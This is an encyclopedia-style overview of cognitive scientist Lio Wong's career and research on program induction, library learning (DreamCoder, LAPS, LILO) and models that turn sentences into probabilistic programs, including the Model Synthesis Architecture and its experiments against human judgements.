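# Lionel (Lio) Wong: career and research on language, programs and models of thought

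## Education, posts and collaborators

Lionel Wong, who goes by Lio, is a cognitive scientist who builds computer models of how people understand language and reason about unfamiliar situations. As of December 2026, Wong is a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University and an incoming assistant professor at Brown University, the same posts listed in Wong's June 2026 CV. Wong is due to join Brown's Department of Cognitive and Psychological Sciences in summer 2027, according to the university's page *Lio Wong*, and is already recruiting graduate students, postdocs and a lab manager.

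On their website, Wong describes language as a feat of computation and asks how the mind manages it. Learners appear to need surprisingly little data, and the human brain uses less energy than a laptop. A related puzzle is how people decide what is worth thinking about. A listener can use only a few of the many facts they know to interpret any one sentence, yet usually picks useful ones. Wong's papers address these puzzles by studying how people learn new concepts, turn sentences into beliefs, and size up unfamiliar problems, and how AI systems could reason alongside people. Many of the papers compare a computer model's answers with those of people in an experiment.

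### From computer science to cognitive science

The earliest entries in Wong's CV are from outside language research. They include a 2012 patent application for a wireless stethoscope that works with a mobile phone and a 2015 genetics paper, with many co-authors, on identifying which genetic variants sit on the same copy of a chromosome. Wong studied computer science at Stanford from 2013 to 2017. The computational linguist Daniel Jurafsky was their academic adviser, and Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist known for self-driving cars, was their thesis adviser. Wong's honours thesis won Stanford's Wegbreit Prize for the best undergraduate thesis in computer science. Wong completed a master's degree in the same subject in 2018.

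Wong spent part of 2017 as an intern at Google Research. *Transfer Learning with Neural AutoML* (2018), which Wong wrote with the Google researchers Houlsby, Lu and Gesmundo, probably came out of that internship, though the CV does not connect the two. AutoML uses machine learning to design other machine-learning systems, and "transfer" here means using what was learned in one design search to help with the next. Wong's doctoral work applied a similar idea to programs instead of neural networks.

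Wong came to study the mind partly by accident, according to their account in the Cognitive Science Society's *2025 Glushko Dissertation Prize Winners* (2025). While crossing the Stanford campus to ask a fiction professor about a master's in creative writing, they ran into a research mentor who helped them apply to graduate school in the sciences instead. They began the PhD at MIT in 2018 expecting to become a computer scientist. Around the fourth year, they sat behind Susan Carey, a psychologist known for her work on how children acquire concepts, at a large dinner, and her tribute to work in the field persuaded them to focus their scientific work on the human mind. Wong's publications suggest a more gradual turn. They were already first author of a paper on modelling expertise at the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting in 2019, though their papers at that meeting became much more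 frequent from 2022. Wong has also published short stories and was founding editor of the audio magazine *Signal Hill*. They connect this to their science by saying they would love to explain "even a sliver" of what people get out of rich and unruly sentences.

Wong completed a PhD in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2024, advised by Joshua Tenenbaum and Jacob Andreas, and stayed on that autumn as a postdoctoral researcher in Tenenbaum's group. On 6 January 2025, Wong joined the Cognitive Tools Lab, directed by the psychologist Judith Fan at Stanford. Wong had already taken two degrees at Stanford, but returned to work in psychology rather than computer science. A fellowship from Stanford's institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) funds the post until 2027. According to Stanford HAI's profile *Lio Wong*, the fellowship is held in partnership with Fan and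 the Psychology Department. One project at the lab studies how readers revise their beliefs and predictions as a short story unfolds. The lab advertised for a research assistant on the project for autumn 2025, and Wong's CV of June 2026 lists no paper on the subject.

### The ideas behind the models

Most of the concepts Wong works with predate Wong's career. One is the language of thought, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor named in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. Fodor argued that people think in an inner code, distinct from English or any other spoken language, with its own symbols and rules for combining them. A common argument for this view is that people who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. For example, anyone who can think that the dog is chasing the postman can also think that the postman is chasing the dog. A simple explanation is that the mind builds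 both thoughts from the same parts.

If thoughts are like expressions in a code, learning a concept may be like writing a short program. Program induction, also called program synthesis from examples, means learning a concept or rule by searching for a short program that reproduces the examples. Suppose a tenant notices that the rubbish lorry came on the 3rd, the 17th and the 31st. The rule "start on the 3rd and keep adding fourteen days" reproduces all three dates and predicts the next one. A list of the dates would also reproduce them but couldn't predict the next, so these methods favour short, general rules.

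The search is hard because the number of possible programs grows rapidly with their length. With ten building blocks to choose from at each step, there are a thousand possible three-step programs and ten billion ten-step programs. Much of Wong's early work at MIT aimed to narrow this search, either by storing useful pieces of code for reuse or by using language as a guide.

Most everyday knowledge is uncertain, unlike a rule about rubbish collection. A probabilistic program uses random choices to describe the possible states of a situation and how likely each is. In *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum give the example of a program that assigns eye colour. One time in ten, it picks blue or brown at random. Otherwise it tosses a coin to choose the mother or the father and copies that parent's colour, which it works out in the same way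 from the grandparents. The program stores each answer, so a person's eye colour stays the same if it is looked up again. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong as biology, but suggest that it may match people's intuitions. Each run of the program produces one possible family, and many runs show how common each kind of family is.

Bayesian inference means revising the probabilities of possible states in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis h and evidence d, the rule is

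P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence equals the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, times the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. In the eye-colour program, the chance that Bob's mother has blue eyes is 0.5 before we know anyone's eye colour. If she has blue eyes and Bob's parents are unrelated, the program gives Bob blue eyes with probability 0.725: 0.05 from the random pick, 0.45 from copying his mother, and 0.225 from copying a father whose eye colour is unknown. The overall chance that Bob has blue eyes is 0.5. If we learn that he does, the probability that his mother has blue eyes rises from 0.5 to 0.725 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.725. If Bob also has a sister with blue eyes, it rises to about 0.82.

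The program describes only how eye colour comes about. Bayesian inference can use this description to answer many different questions, including questions about mothers given their children, without instructions for reasoning backwards. This is much of the appeal of the probabilistic language of thought, the hypothesis that people think by composing and running something like probabilistic programs. It adds degrees of belief to Fodor's idea of a code whose parts recombine. Goodman and colleagues treat human concepts as functions in such a language, so "eye colour" can call on "mother" and "father", as in the example.

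They also state a theorem that the mathematical core of their programming language can represent any probability distribution a computer can calculate. This makes the hypothesis very general, but it isn't evidence that people think this way, because a language that can express every computable model rules out very few of them. The evidence has to come from experiments in which specific programs predict what people will say. Goodman and colleagues also describe their all-purpose inference procedure as simple and effective "if not generally practical", because the computation can take far too long. Wong's question about how people manage with so little computation starts from this problem.

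Language models came into this research later. They are neural networks that learn to predict text and can produce both prose and code. In Wong's recent papers, a language model typically writes the code and a separate program for probabilistic inference does the reasoning.

Tenenbaum (2026) argues for this kind of division in an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. He observes that animals and infants learn about the world and make sensible decisions without language, and that language vastly extends those abilities. He would therefore use language models to model language use, and connect them to separate models of thought without words. Others in AI disagree and expect a single large network to handle both.

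### The thesis and its prize

Wong defended the thesis on 6 August 2024. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences announced a committee chaired by Roger Levy, with Judith Fan, Laura Schulz and the two advisers as members. In *From Words to Worlds*, Wong asks what people understand when they understand language. Wong proposes a framework called rational meaning construction, in which understanding a sentence means translating it into code in a probabilistic language of thought.

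The first half deals with sentences about particular situations. In the eye-colour example, "Bob's sister has blue eyes" would become evidence, and "What colour are his mother's eyes?" would become a query for the program to answer. Wong presents similar examples and experiments from many domains of knowledge.

The second half of the thesis is about language that conveys general knowledge. A listener can use a sentence such as "eye colour runs in families", which is about families in general, to work out what the program itself should look like. Wong presents a model that learns theories from generic sentences like this one, including sentences that presuppose the general fact without stating it. An extended version also learns from feedback from the environment. Another model learns the meanings of new words from scratch, with very little linguistic data. It relies on how compactly a learner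 can represent a meaning and how efficiently the words serve communication. The two halves match the two puzzles on Wong's website, how people use language and how they learn from it. The thesis ends with open questions about both.

The thesis won a Robert J. Glushko Dissertation Prize in 2025, one of six that year. The Cognitive Science Society's announcement lists Wong's university as Stanford, but the degree is from MIT. Under the rules in the society's *Glushko Dissertation Prize*, a winning thesis should go beyond any single field within cognitive science, as Wong's does by drawing on linguistics, psychology and programming languages. Each winner receives $10,000 to spend without conditions. The underlying research had already received an honourable mention for the William James Prize of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 2023.

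### Collaborators

Every paper in Wong's CV has co-authors, so it matters who led each one. Only the stethoscope patent is Wong's alone. In these fields, the first author has usually done most of the work, the last is often a supervisor, and an asterisk marks people who contributed equally.

Tenenbaum, a professor of computational cognitive science at MIT, is a co-author of most of the papers from 2019 onwards. He brought to this work the Bayesian view that common sense is largely probabilistic inference over structured models of the world. Andreas works on natural language processing. He first appears as a co-author in 2021, on a paper Wong led about using language to help a computer learn programs.

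Wong worked on program induction with Kevin Ellis, including on DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs and builds a library of code as it goes. Ellis is the first author and Wong the second. Gabriel Grand has worked with Wong on both programs and language. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), which Wong and Grand wrote with colleagues as equal first authors, gave the first full account of rational meaning construction. Grand later led LILO, one of DreamCoder's successors.

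Katherine Collins and Cedegao Zhang led or co-led much of the later work on reasoning. Collins and Wong co-led a 2022 study comparing people and language models on unusual reasoning problems, and Collins has since led several papers on AI systems as partners in thinking. Zhang led a 2023 paper on how people understand descriptions of physical scenes and was first author of the group's initial study of how people judge games they have never played. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang et al., 2025) expanded that study to 121 games and more than 1,000 participants. It lists Wong as one of five equal contributors.

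The philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson is the last author of the 2025 paper on the Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA), which Wong and Collins led. The paper proposes that a reasoner builds a small probabilistic model for each new situation and then draws inferences within it. It addresses the old philosophical problem of how a thinker with limited time finds the few relevant facts among everything it knows. Wong had also been last author on some papers by then, including a 2023 paper led by Lance Ying about inferring people's goals from written descriptions.

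Fan had worked with Wong well before the move to Stanford. She was the last author of a 2022 paper on what people's descriptions of objects reveal about the concepts they use, with Wong, Grand and William McCarthy as equal first authors. In 2023 she and Wong ran a workshop on how the mind discovers useful abstractions. According to Stanford University's page *Judith Ellen Fan*, her lab studies how people use physical representations of thought to learn, communicate and solve problems. In 2026 she co-wrote a paper with Collins, Wong and Tenenbaum on what it would take for people and AI systems to think together over months or years, not just in one conversation.

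## Learning new concepts as programs, with help from language

Making a program shorter narrows the search for it. Programmers who keep writing the same few lines usually give them a name and then write only the name. Library learning automates this by finding pieces of code that recur across solved tasks and storing them as named functions for later use.

Wong's main early work on the idea was DreamCoder, a system they built with Ellis and others. Ellis, Wong and colleagues released a long account of it, *DreamCoder* (2020), then presented a shorter paper, also titled *DreamCoder* (2021), at a programming-languages conference. A journal version followed in 2023.

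### How DreamCoder learns

DreamCoder starts with some basic functions and typically 100 to 200 training tasks, many of which consist of a few example inputs with their correct outputs. It then repeats a cycle of three phases named after waking and sleeping.

In the waking phase, the system searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks. A neural network estimates from the examples which functions are likely to help. The system tries programs in order of estimated probability until time runs out, and keeps up to five working programs for each task. In the abstraction phase, it looks for pieces that these programs share and adds the most useful ones to its library.

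The dreaming phase trains the network. The solved tasks alone are too few, so DreamCoder also assembles random programs from its library, runs them, and treats the results as new tasks. It searches for the most probable solution to each invented task and trains the network to predict that solution, even if the original random program was different. The network thus learns to produce one standard program rather than its many equivalents. The invented tasks become richer as the library grows. In the drawing tasks, they progress from mostly single lines to elaborate patterns.

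A rough calculation shows why the library and the network are both needed. With ten functions to choose from, a six-step solution is one of a million possible programs. If adding two functions shortens the solution to three steps, it is one of only 12³ = 1,728. But a bigger library also means more options at each step, which the network offsets by giving most of them a low probability.

### What makes a good library

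Suppose a system has written three programs for a café that adds 20% tax to its prices and rounds to the nearest pound. They add up a bill, work out the change from £10, and find the price of the dearer drink:

```
plus(round(times(1.2, soup)), round(times(1.2, bread)))
minus(10, round(times(1.2, soup)))
max(round(times(1.2, tea)), round(times(1.2, coffee)))
```

If every function, number and item counts as one symbol, the programs contain 24 symbols. The system could instead store the repeated piece as `with_tax(x) = round(times(1.2, x))` and write:

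```
plus(with_tax(soup), with_tax(bread))
minus(10, with_tax(soup))
max(with_tax(tea), with_tax(coffee))
```

The programs now contain 14 symbols, and the body of the new function adds four, for a total of 18. Each use saves two symbols, so the function must be used at least three times to reduce the total length.

DreamCoder makes this trade-off by looking for the library L with the highest score:

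score(L) = P(L) × ∏ₓ max_ρ [ P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L) ]

x is a task, ρ is a program for it, and ∏ means multiplying the results for all the tasks. P(L) is the probability of the library before any tasks are given, and it falls as the total length of the library's functions grows. Without this factor, the system could store every solution whole. P(x | ρ) measures whether the program fits the task. It is 1 if the program reproduces the examples and 0 if it doesn't. For programs with random choices, it is the probability of producing the observed data. P(ρ | L) is the product of the probabilities of the functions in the program, so it is higher for short programs built from common functions.

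This is Bayesian inference with libraries as the hypotheses and tasks as the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of lengths, much as in the café example. The conference version of the formula also adds up the probabilities of several programs per task and fits a weight for each function.

Shared code is often harder to spot than in the café example. One program might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from each. In DreamCoder's most basic language, the two have few meaningful pieces in common. Both can be rewritten to use "map", a function that applies any operation to every item in a list, but there are about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. DreamCoder stores them in a compact form that shares common parts, which cuts the search from centuries to minutes.

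### Results in eight domains

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on list processing, text editing, drawing, building block towers, text patterns such as phone numbers, curve fitting, physical laws and basic recursive programming. In list processing, it learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and finally learned to sort. Its sorting program makes five function calls. Written in the starting language, the same program makes 32 and would take more than 10⁷² years to find by brute force.

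Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, with ten minutes per problem. After learning, it solved 79.6%. With an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the competition's best entry under the same conditions. DreamCoder also solved nearly all the unseen drawing and tower tasks, while no alternative solved more than 60%. The alternatives included versions without the library or without the network, so both contributed.

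In physics, DreamCoder began with arithmetic and simple list operations, built up the basics of vector algebra, and then learned 93% of 60 laws and identities. It also learned a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. However, the researchers had generated the data from the known formulas, which is very different from discovering laws through experiments. The method also needs a set of tasks chosen so that the easy ones teach functions that help with the hard ones.

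### Descriptions as a guide

The library that best compresses past solutions isn't always the best for new tasks. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (Wong, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that draws a hexagon with sides three units long. Compression may favour a function that varies the number of sides but fixes their length at three. A programmer would probably let the length vary too, expecting to need polygons of other sizes.

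Wong led this paper, which presents LAPS (Language for Abstraction and Program Search), a system that extends DreamCoder with short descriptions of the training tasks, such as "large six gon". A simple translation model estimates how strongly each function is associated with each word. In the score, P(ρ | L) becomes P(ρ | L) × P(d | ρ, L), where d is the description. LAPS also favours libraries whose functions match individual words, so repeated use of "gon" in descriptions of polygons counts in favour of a general polygon function.

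The descriptions also guide the search. In the dreaming phase, LAPS generates a description for each invented program and trains the network on descriptions and examples together. When the description of a new task includes "small nine gon", the network can favour the polygon function. One version adds an assumption from research on language learning, that an unfamiliar word probably refers to something new, so it links new words to functions it has rarely used.

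LAPS doesn't need descriptions after training, because it keeps the library they helped it learn. For example, a polygon function shortens a drawing program even if the picture has no description, and a network can learn to search the improved library from examples alone. The table shows the percentage of unseen tasks each system solved.

| System | Text editing | Drawing | Reasoning about scenes |
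|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, no descriptions | 33.4 | 49.6 | 67.8 |
| LAPS, descriptions in training and testing | 54.6 | 98.2 | 95.6 |
| LAPS, descriptions in training only | 52.4 | 91.0 | 95.6 |
| LAPS, human descriptions throughout | 48.6 | 58.6 | 95.6 |

The figures for drawings come from each system's best run. On average, DreamCoder solved 42.6% of the drawings and LAPS with descriptions solved 82.0%. To test the libraries alone, Wong and colleagues ran a plain search without the neural network. With the LAPS library, the search solved 62.2% of the drawings and 93.0% of the scene tasks, compared with 41.4% and 53.6% with DreamCoder's library.

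Most of these results relied on descriptions generated from templates, which use words very consistently. When the system was trained and tested on human descriptions, it lost most of its advantage on drawings. A system trained on template descriptions still solved 89.2% of the drawings when tested with human descriptions, so the main difficulty was probably learning from people's more varied wording. The paper proposes LAPS as a possible model of human concept learning but includes no experiment on how people learn.

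### Faster compression and the arrival of language models

DreamCoder's compression method scaled poorly to long programs because the number of possible rewritings grew so fast. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, introduced a faster tool called Stitch. Wong was the third of seven authors. Stitch starts with the outline of a function and fills in the gaps. In the café example, it might start with `round(?)`, which matches the code in five places. Filling the gap can't add matches, so Stitch can calculate the most that any finished version could save, and drop the outline if it has already found a function that saves more. On DreamCoder's tasks, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster, used about a hundredth of the memory and usually compressed the programs at least as well. Unlike DreamCoder, it can't by itself discover functions such as map,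 which take other functions as inputs.

By 2023, language models could write many of these programs directly. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), on which Wong was the second of seven authors, combined a language model with Stitch. OpenAI's Codex writes programs from task descriptions, a conventional search looks for others, and Stitch compresses the results. A language model then names and explains each new function. The researchers added this step because unnamed functions had made the model perform worse. With labels such as "fn_42", its average score on text editing fell from 76% to 53%. Descriptive names raised it to 63%.

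LILO beat a language-guided version of DreamCoder by 33 percentage points on text editing, 20 on drawing and 2 on scenes. On text editing and scenes, nearly all of this gain came from the language model. With the conventional search but no library, the model averaged 76.6% on text editing and 96.4% on scenes, almost the same as LILO's 77.1% and 96.8%. The library made a clear difference only on drawing, where LILO averaged 49.0%, compared with 37.8% without it, though LILO's three runs there varied widely.

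*Learning adaptive planning representations with natural language guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023) applied library learning to actions. The paper appeared at a 2024 machine-learning conference as *Learning Grounded Action Abstractions from Language*, with Wong, Jiayuan Mao and Pratyusha Sharma as equal first authors. In their system, Ada, a language model proposes actions such as heating an object, along with each action's requirements and effects. A conventional planner combines the actions, and Ada keeps those that work reliably in a simulated environment. Ada solved 79% of a set of household tasks, while the best of three alternatives solved 21%. Another alternative, in which the language model both wrote a library of Python skills and did the planning, accumulated hundreds of skills but solved 2% of the tasks. All the systems used GPT-3.5, which was poor at planning, so the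 gap is weak evidence about current models.

### What library learning offers now

These systems are now part of the history of AI methods. Language models write most code at the leading AI companies, and they can solve problems like DreamCoder's without a specially built library. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) calls the drawing and date problems typical of classic library learning "highly simple".

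Some evidence also suggests that language models make little use of libraries they write themselves. LEGO-Prover, for example, turns informal mathematical proofs into computer-checkable ones and stores lemmas, or intermediate results, for later use. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) found that it very rarely reused them. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined it with several models and found no stored lemma that helped directly in more than one finished proof. LEGO-Prover also showed no advantage over a simpler method when both used the same amount of computation. It had seemed better with some models, but each of its attempts used roughly 6 to 14 times as much computation. These results are stronger evidence against LEGO-Prover's approach than against DreamCoder's, because LEGO-Prover stores lemmas that a language model predicts will be useful, while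 DreamCoder stores functions that shorten solutions it has already found.

Many AI agents now use a looser kind of library made up of "skills", folders of instructions and sometimes code that an agent can load when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that curated skills raised scores by 18 to 25 percentage points in three set-ups, while skills the model wrote for itself lowered them by 8 to 11.5 points. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), even curated skills worsened results on 13 of the 87 tasks in the wider *SkillsBench* study.

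*SkillAxe* (2026) reports a better result for model-written skills than *SkillsBench*. It tested an Excel assistant with a shared library of skills that grows as the assistant fails in new ways. The assistant passed 52% of tests with 22 refined skills, the same as with 69 unrefined ones and far more than with none. The studies may differ because the model in *SkillsBench* wrote its skills without first trying to solve the task, though they also used different tasks.

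The case for library learning is stronger when the aim is to keep code manageable. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 series of programming requests, with each request building on the last. The agents had rewritten existing code in 13.8% of the series after the first request and in 50.8% by the fifth. The share of tests they passed barely changed, but every duplicate is another place where the same bug may need fixing. The agents had opened almost all of their own earlier functions, yet they used fewer of them as the work went on. Most experiments on DreamCoder and its successors counted only solved tasks, so they would miss this problem.

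Compression could help remove such duplicates afterwards. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) samples several possible libraries and picks the one that makes the code shortest overall, which is essentially DreamCoder's criterion. This approach beat REGAL, an earlier library-learning method, on new problems. *VeriBase* (2026) extends library learning to code with mathematical proofs of correctness, so later programs can reuse the proofs along with the functions.

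Library learning is still useful as a theory of how people think. DreamCoder compresses solutions it already has, but people often have to decide what is worth remembering before they know what they will face next. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies this problem and compares the libraries people build with those built by models based on language models. Wong also co-authored two papers, from 2024 and 2025, that use library learning to find structure in logographic writing, in which characters stand for words or parts of words.

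## Turning sentences into probabilistic models

In LAPS, a description such as "small nine gon" helped a computer find a program for a drawing. Wong and colleagues give language a bigger role in *From Word Models to World Models*. In their framework, rational meaning construction, a language model translates sentences into code and a separate procedure draws the inferences.

They make this split because the links between words and meanings recur across conversations, so a system can learn them once and reuse them. But the situations people talk about are often new, so old patterns help less with them.

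### A tug-of-war tournament

The paper's main example is a story about a tug-of-war tournament among its own authors. Josh beats Lio, then Alex, then the two of them together. The listener starts with a general model of the sport. Each player has a strength, which follows a bell curve centred on 50, and a level of laziness, which determines how often they pull at less than full strength. Sentences then become three kinds of code. In simplified notation, they look like this:

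```
define     stronger_than(a, b) = strength(a) > strength(b)
condition  won_against([josh], [lio])
condition  won_against([josh], [alex])
condition  not won_against([lio, alex], [josh])
query      stronger_than(gabe, josh)
```

A definition adds a concept, such as "stronger than" or "the faculty team", that later sentences can use. A condition records a fact and rules out every situation that contradicts it. A query is a question, such as whether a newcomer called Gabe is stronger than Josh.

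OpenAI's Codex translated the sentences, prompted with the model of the sport and a few sample translations. It turned "still could not beat Josh" into a negated victory, as in the fourth line. It also gave vague words numeric thresholds, so "pretty strong" became a strength above 60 and "real slackers" a laziness above 0.9. "Even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex pulled well together, but the code leaves this out.

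To answer a query, the inference procedure simulates the tournament many times, discards the runs that contradict a condition, and counts the answers in the rest. With 1,000 simulations, it gave Gabe a 23.9% chance of beating Josh.

A much simpler model, which is an illustration and not the one in the paper, shows the arithmetic. Suppose each player is strong or weak with equal probability, the stronger player always wins, and a coin toss decides matches between equals. If Josh is strong, he beats an unknown player with probability 3/4, because he always beats a weak one and beats a strong one half the time. If he is weak, the probability is 1/4. One win therefore raises the probability that Josh is strong from 1/2 to

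(3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2) = 3/4

A second win, over another unknown player, raises it to

(3/4)² / ((3/4)² + (1/4)²) = 9/10

After losing to Josh, Lio has a 1/4 chance of being strong. Josh's later win over Alex also raises this chance to 3/10, even though Lio hasn't played again, because losing to Josh is now weaker evidence that Lio is weak.

Suppose Gabe beats Josh. The probability that Gabe is strong rises from 1/2 to 11/12, and Josh's falls from 9/10 to 3/4. If we then learn that Josh wasn't trying and pulled like a weak player, Gabe's probability drops to 2/3 and Josh's returns to 9/10. Josh's laziness partly explains the result, so the win is weaker evidence that Gabe is strong. In the paper's full model, too, Gabe's win counts for less if Josh is often lazy.

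### Four domains, but no test against people

The tournament is an example from the first of the paper's four domains, reasoning about uncertain events. The others are logical reasoning about relations, reasoning about visual and physical scenes, and social reasoning about people's goals and plans. For scenes and plans, the probabilistic program can call other software, such as a physics simulator or a planner.

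The example for relations is a family in which Avery and Blake have the same father, Charlie, who is Dana's grandfather. Dana's parent is probably Avery or Blake, though it could be another sibling of theirs who hasn't been mentioned. Learning that Blake has two children makes Blake more likely to be the parent. Learning that Dana is an only child then rules Blake out. These inferences require both probability and strict logic, and a probabilistic program can handle both.

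Wong and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and didn't test them against human data. Earlier experiments had shown that a hand-written model of tug-of-war closely predicts people's judgements, but those experiments didn't involve translation by a language model.

A language model can also answer such questions directly, so a separate inference step may be unnecessary. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the language models of the time sometimes seemed to approximate the same reasoning internally. In their informal checks, however, the models' answers often diverged from the researchers' intuitions on more complicated versions of the examples. They also argue that separate inference keeps the answers consistent with one another and gives a full range of probabilities for each. The consistency argument still matters, but informal checks from 2023 are weak evidence about the language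 models of 2026.

### Deciding what belongs in the model

In the tug-of-war example, the researchers decided in advance that strength and laziness mattered. If a friend adds that a player called Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match, the model can't use this fact because it has no variable for injuries. The 2023 paper explores how new sentences could extend a model, but a listener often has to work out what else is relevant without being told. Including everything that might matter would make inference far too slow. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem.

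Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, offer the Model Synthesis Architecture (MSA) as an account of how people cope with it. The MSA relies on an approximation:

P(A | τ, K) ≈ P(A | M)

A is the answer, τ is the problem, K is everything the reasoner knows, and M is a small model built from the relevant part of K. Even exact inference within M can give a badly wrong answer if M leaves out something important.

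The system builds and uses M in five steps. One of the paper's examples includes Kay's injury:

1. **Parse.** The language model translates the sentences into code, such as `condition pulled_muscle(kay, match_1)`. No function called `pulled_muscle` exists yet, so this is a placeholder.
2. **Retrieve background.** The language model writes down in English what seems relevant. Strength varies between players, for example, and a pulled muscle is rare but weakens a player in later matches.
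3. **Sketch dependencies.** It lists which things depend on which. How hard a player pulls depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries.
4. **Write the program.** It turns the notes into code with specific numbers. Here, players have a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in each match and then pull at 70% of their usual strength.
5. **Infer.** A separate procedure runs the program many times and discards the runs that contradict the facts, as in the tug-of-war example.

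For each simulated person, the system produced eight versions of the background and dependencies, and the language model scored them to pick the best. The only check on the final program was whether it ran and returned answers, so nothing tested whether numbers such as 5% or 70% were reasonable.

The MSA's small models also save less computation during inference than their size might suggest. If a player has a 5% chance of injury, the procedure discards at least 95% of its runs to keep those in which Kay is hurt. For stories with details like this, the researchers halved the number of samples per program from 1,000 to 500.

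### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues tested the MSA on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing, and a biathlon that combined skiing and shooting. Each story gave some results and came with eight questions. Three were about athletes' underlying strength, three about their effort or shooting accuracy in a particular match, and two about who would win a new match. The questions were related, so the answers could show whether someone was reasoning from a consistent picture of the tournament. People answered each question with five clicks on a scale and could spread the clicks out to show uncertainty.

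| Experiment | What people read besides the results | Stories | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full explanation of how the sport works | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | A brief description that names the main factors | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | A brief description and a new detail written by someone else | 9 | 20 |

For the third experiment, another 20 people acted as sports commentators and wrote details that would change their own predictions, such as that an athlete's energy drink had just kicked in or that a canoeist was new to the sport. The researchers chose nine of the 81 comments, each about a single athlete, and left out general remarks like "it's raining". This selection made the test less open-ended than the paper's title suggests.

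The MSA used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as its language model. The researchers compared the MSA with Llama alone, which answered either directly or after reasoning in words. The first two experiments also included hand-written probabilistic programs for each sport. The third couldn't, because those programs couldn't represent the new details.

The researchers measured the fit with R², the squared correlation between the average answers of people and of each system. They also compared the full spread of answers. As a benchmark, they repeatedly split the human judges into two random halves and compared the two. The MSA's R² with people generally fell within the 95% range for these human comparisons, and its spread of answers was about as close to people's as one half's was to the other's. This is a good result, but the test was not very demanding because people's answers varied a lot and the range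 was wide.

Llama alone matched people's judgments less well overall, and the gap was largest in the third experiment. One weakness was that it gave too much weight to surprising results. In a canoeing story, athlete A's teams usually beat athlete C's but lost once. People judged C to be weaker than average, while Llama rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C would beat A next time. In the biathlon, however, Llama and the MSA matched people's judgments about equally well. The researchers suggest that this may be because many participants didn't know the sport.

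When brief descriptions replaced the full ones, people's answers about canoe racing changed noticeably, but the MSA's barely changed. People presumably filled in the missing details in different ways. The R² between the MSA's canoeing answers in the two experiments was 0.99 for strength, 0.92 for effort and 0.98 for predictions.

### How much the symbolic step explains

Llama-3.1-70B is a weak baseline by the standards of 2026, and the study included no reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems before answering. Wong and colleagues expect such models to do better alone and also to write better programs inside an MSA, but their experiments can't show which gain would be larger. *Modeling Open World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, a version of the study for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also tests cut-down versions of the system, but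 the advantage it reports is again over the base language model alone. A stronger model might also answer more accurately but match people less well, since people make mistakes. The case for the MSA as a theory of human thought therefore doesn't depend entirely on whether it makes AI more accurate.

The comparison was also uneven. The MSA's prompts included worked examples with complete programs for the other two sports, which had a similar structure to the one in the test. Llama by itself received only the story and the instructions given to people. Some of the MSA's advantage may have come from these examples rather than from running a program.

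The MSA depended heavily on its examples, as the researchers acknowledge, and often copied them too closely. It could rearrange their parts to suit a new sport but struggled to invent new parts. In the third experiment, it had trouble with comments such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers supplied functions for events before and after a given match. The MSA's advantage over Llama was largest in this experiment, where it needed this extra help. Wong and colleagues suggest using larger language models or training them specifically to write such programs. They also propose adding library learning.

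Wong and colleagues claim only that people's answers are consistent with Bayesian inference in a small model. A close fit to people's judgements doesn't show that people run programs like these in their heads, because different mental processes can produce the same answers. Even the MSA's version of this account doesn't fit some of their data, in which people's answers clustered around a few values while the MSA's were smoother and more uncertain. The researchers suggest that reaction times and systematic shifts in people's judgements could help distinguish between theories that predict similar answers.

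### Other minds and medical diagnosis

Lance Ying, who led the 2023 paper on inferring goals from written descriptions, led two related papers in 2025 that extend the approach beyond sport to reasoning about other minds. One, co-written with Wong, is about how people understand sentences about what someone knows or believes. The other presents a method that uses language to build a model of a rational agent on the spot, then uses that model to reason about the agent's mind.

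*Medical Model Synthesis Architectures* (Collins, Berke and colleagues, 2026) applies the MSA to medical diagnosis. Wong is one of its three joint senior authors. The system, MedMSA, reads a short description of a patient, writes programs that link possible illnesses to symptoms, and estimates the probability of each illness.

The researchers wrote four descriptions of a patient called Sean, who has chest pain and feels light-headed. The first gives only these symptoms. In the second, he is over 60 and doesn't exercise. In the third, he is a teenage athlete. In the fourth, the teenager's chest also makes a clicking or crunching noise, which could mean a collapsed lung. The story comes from a real case in an author's family.

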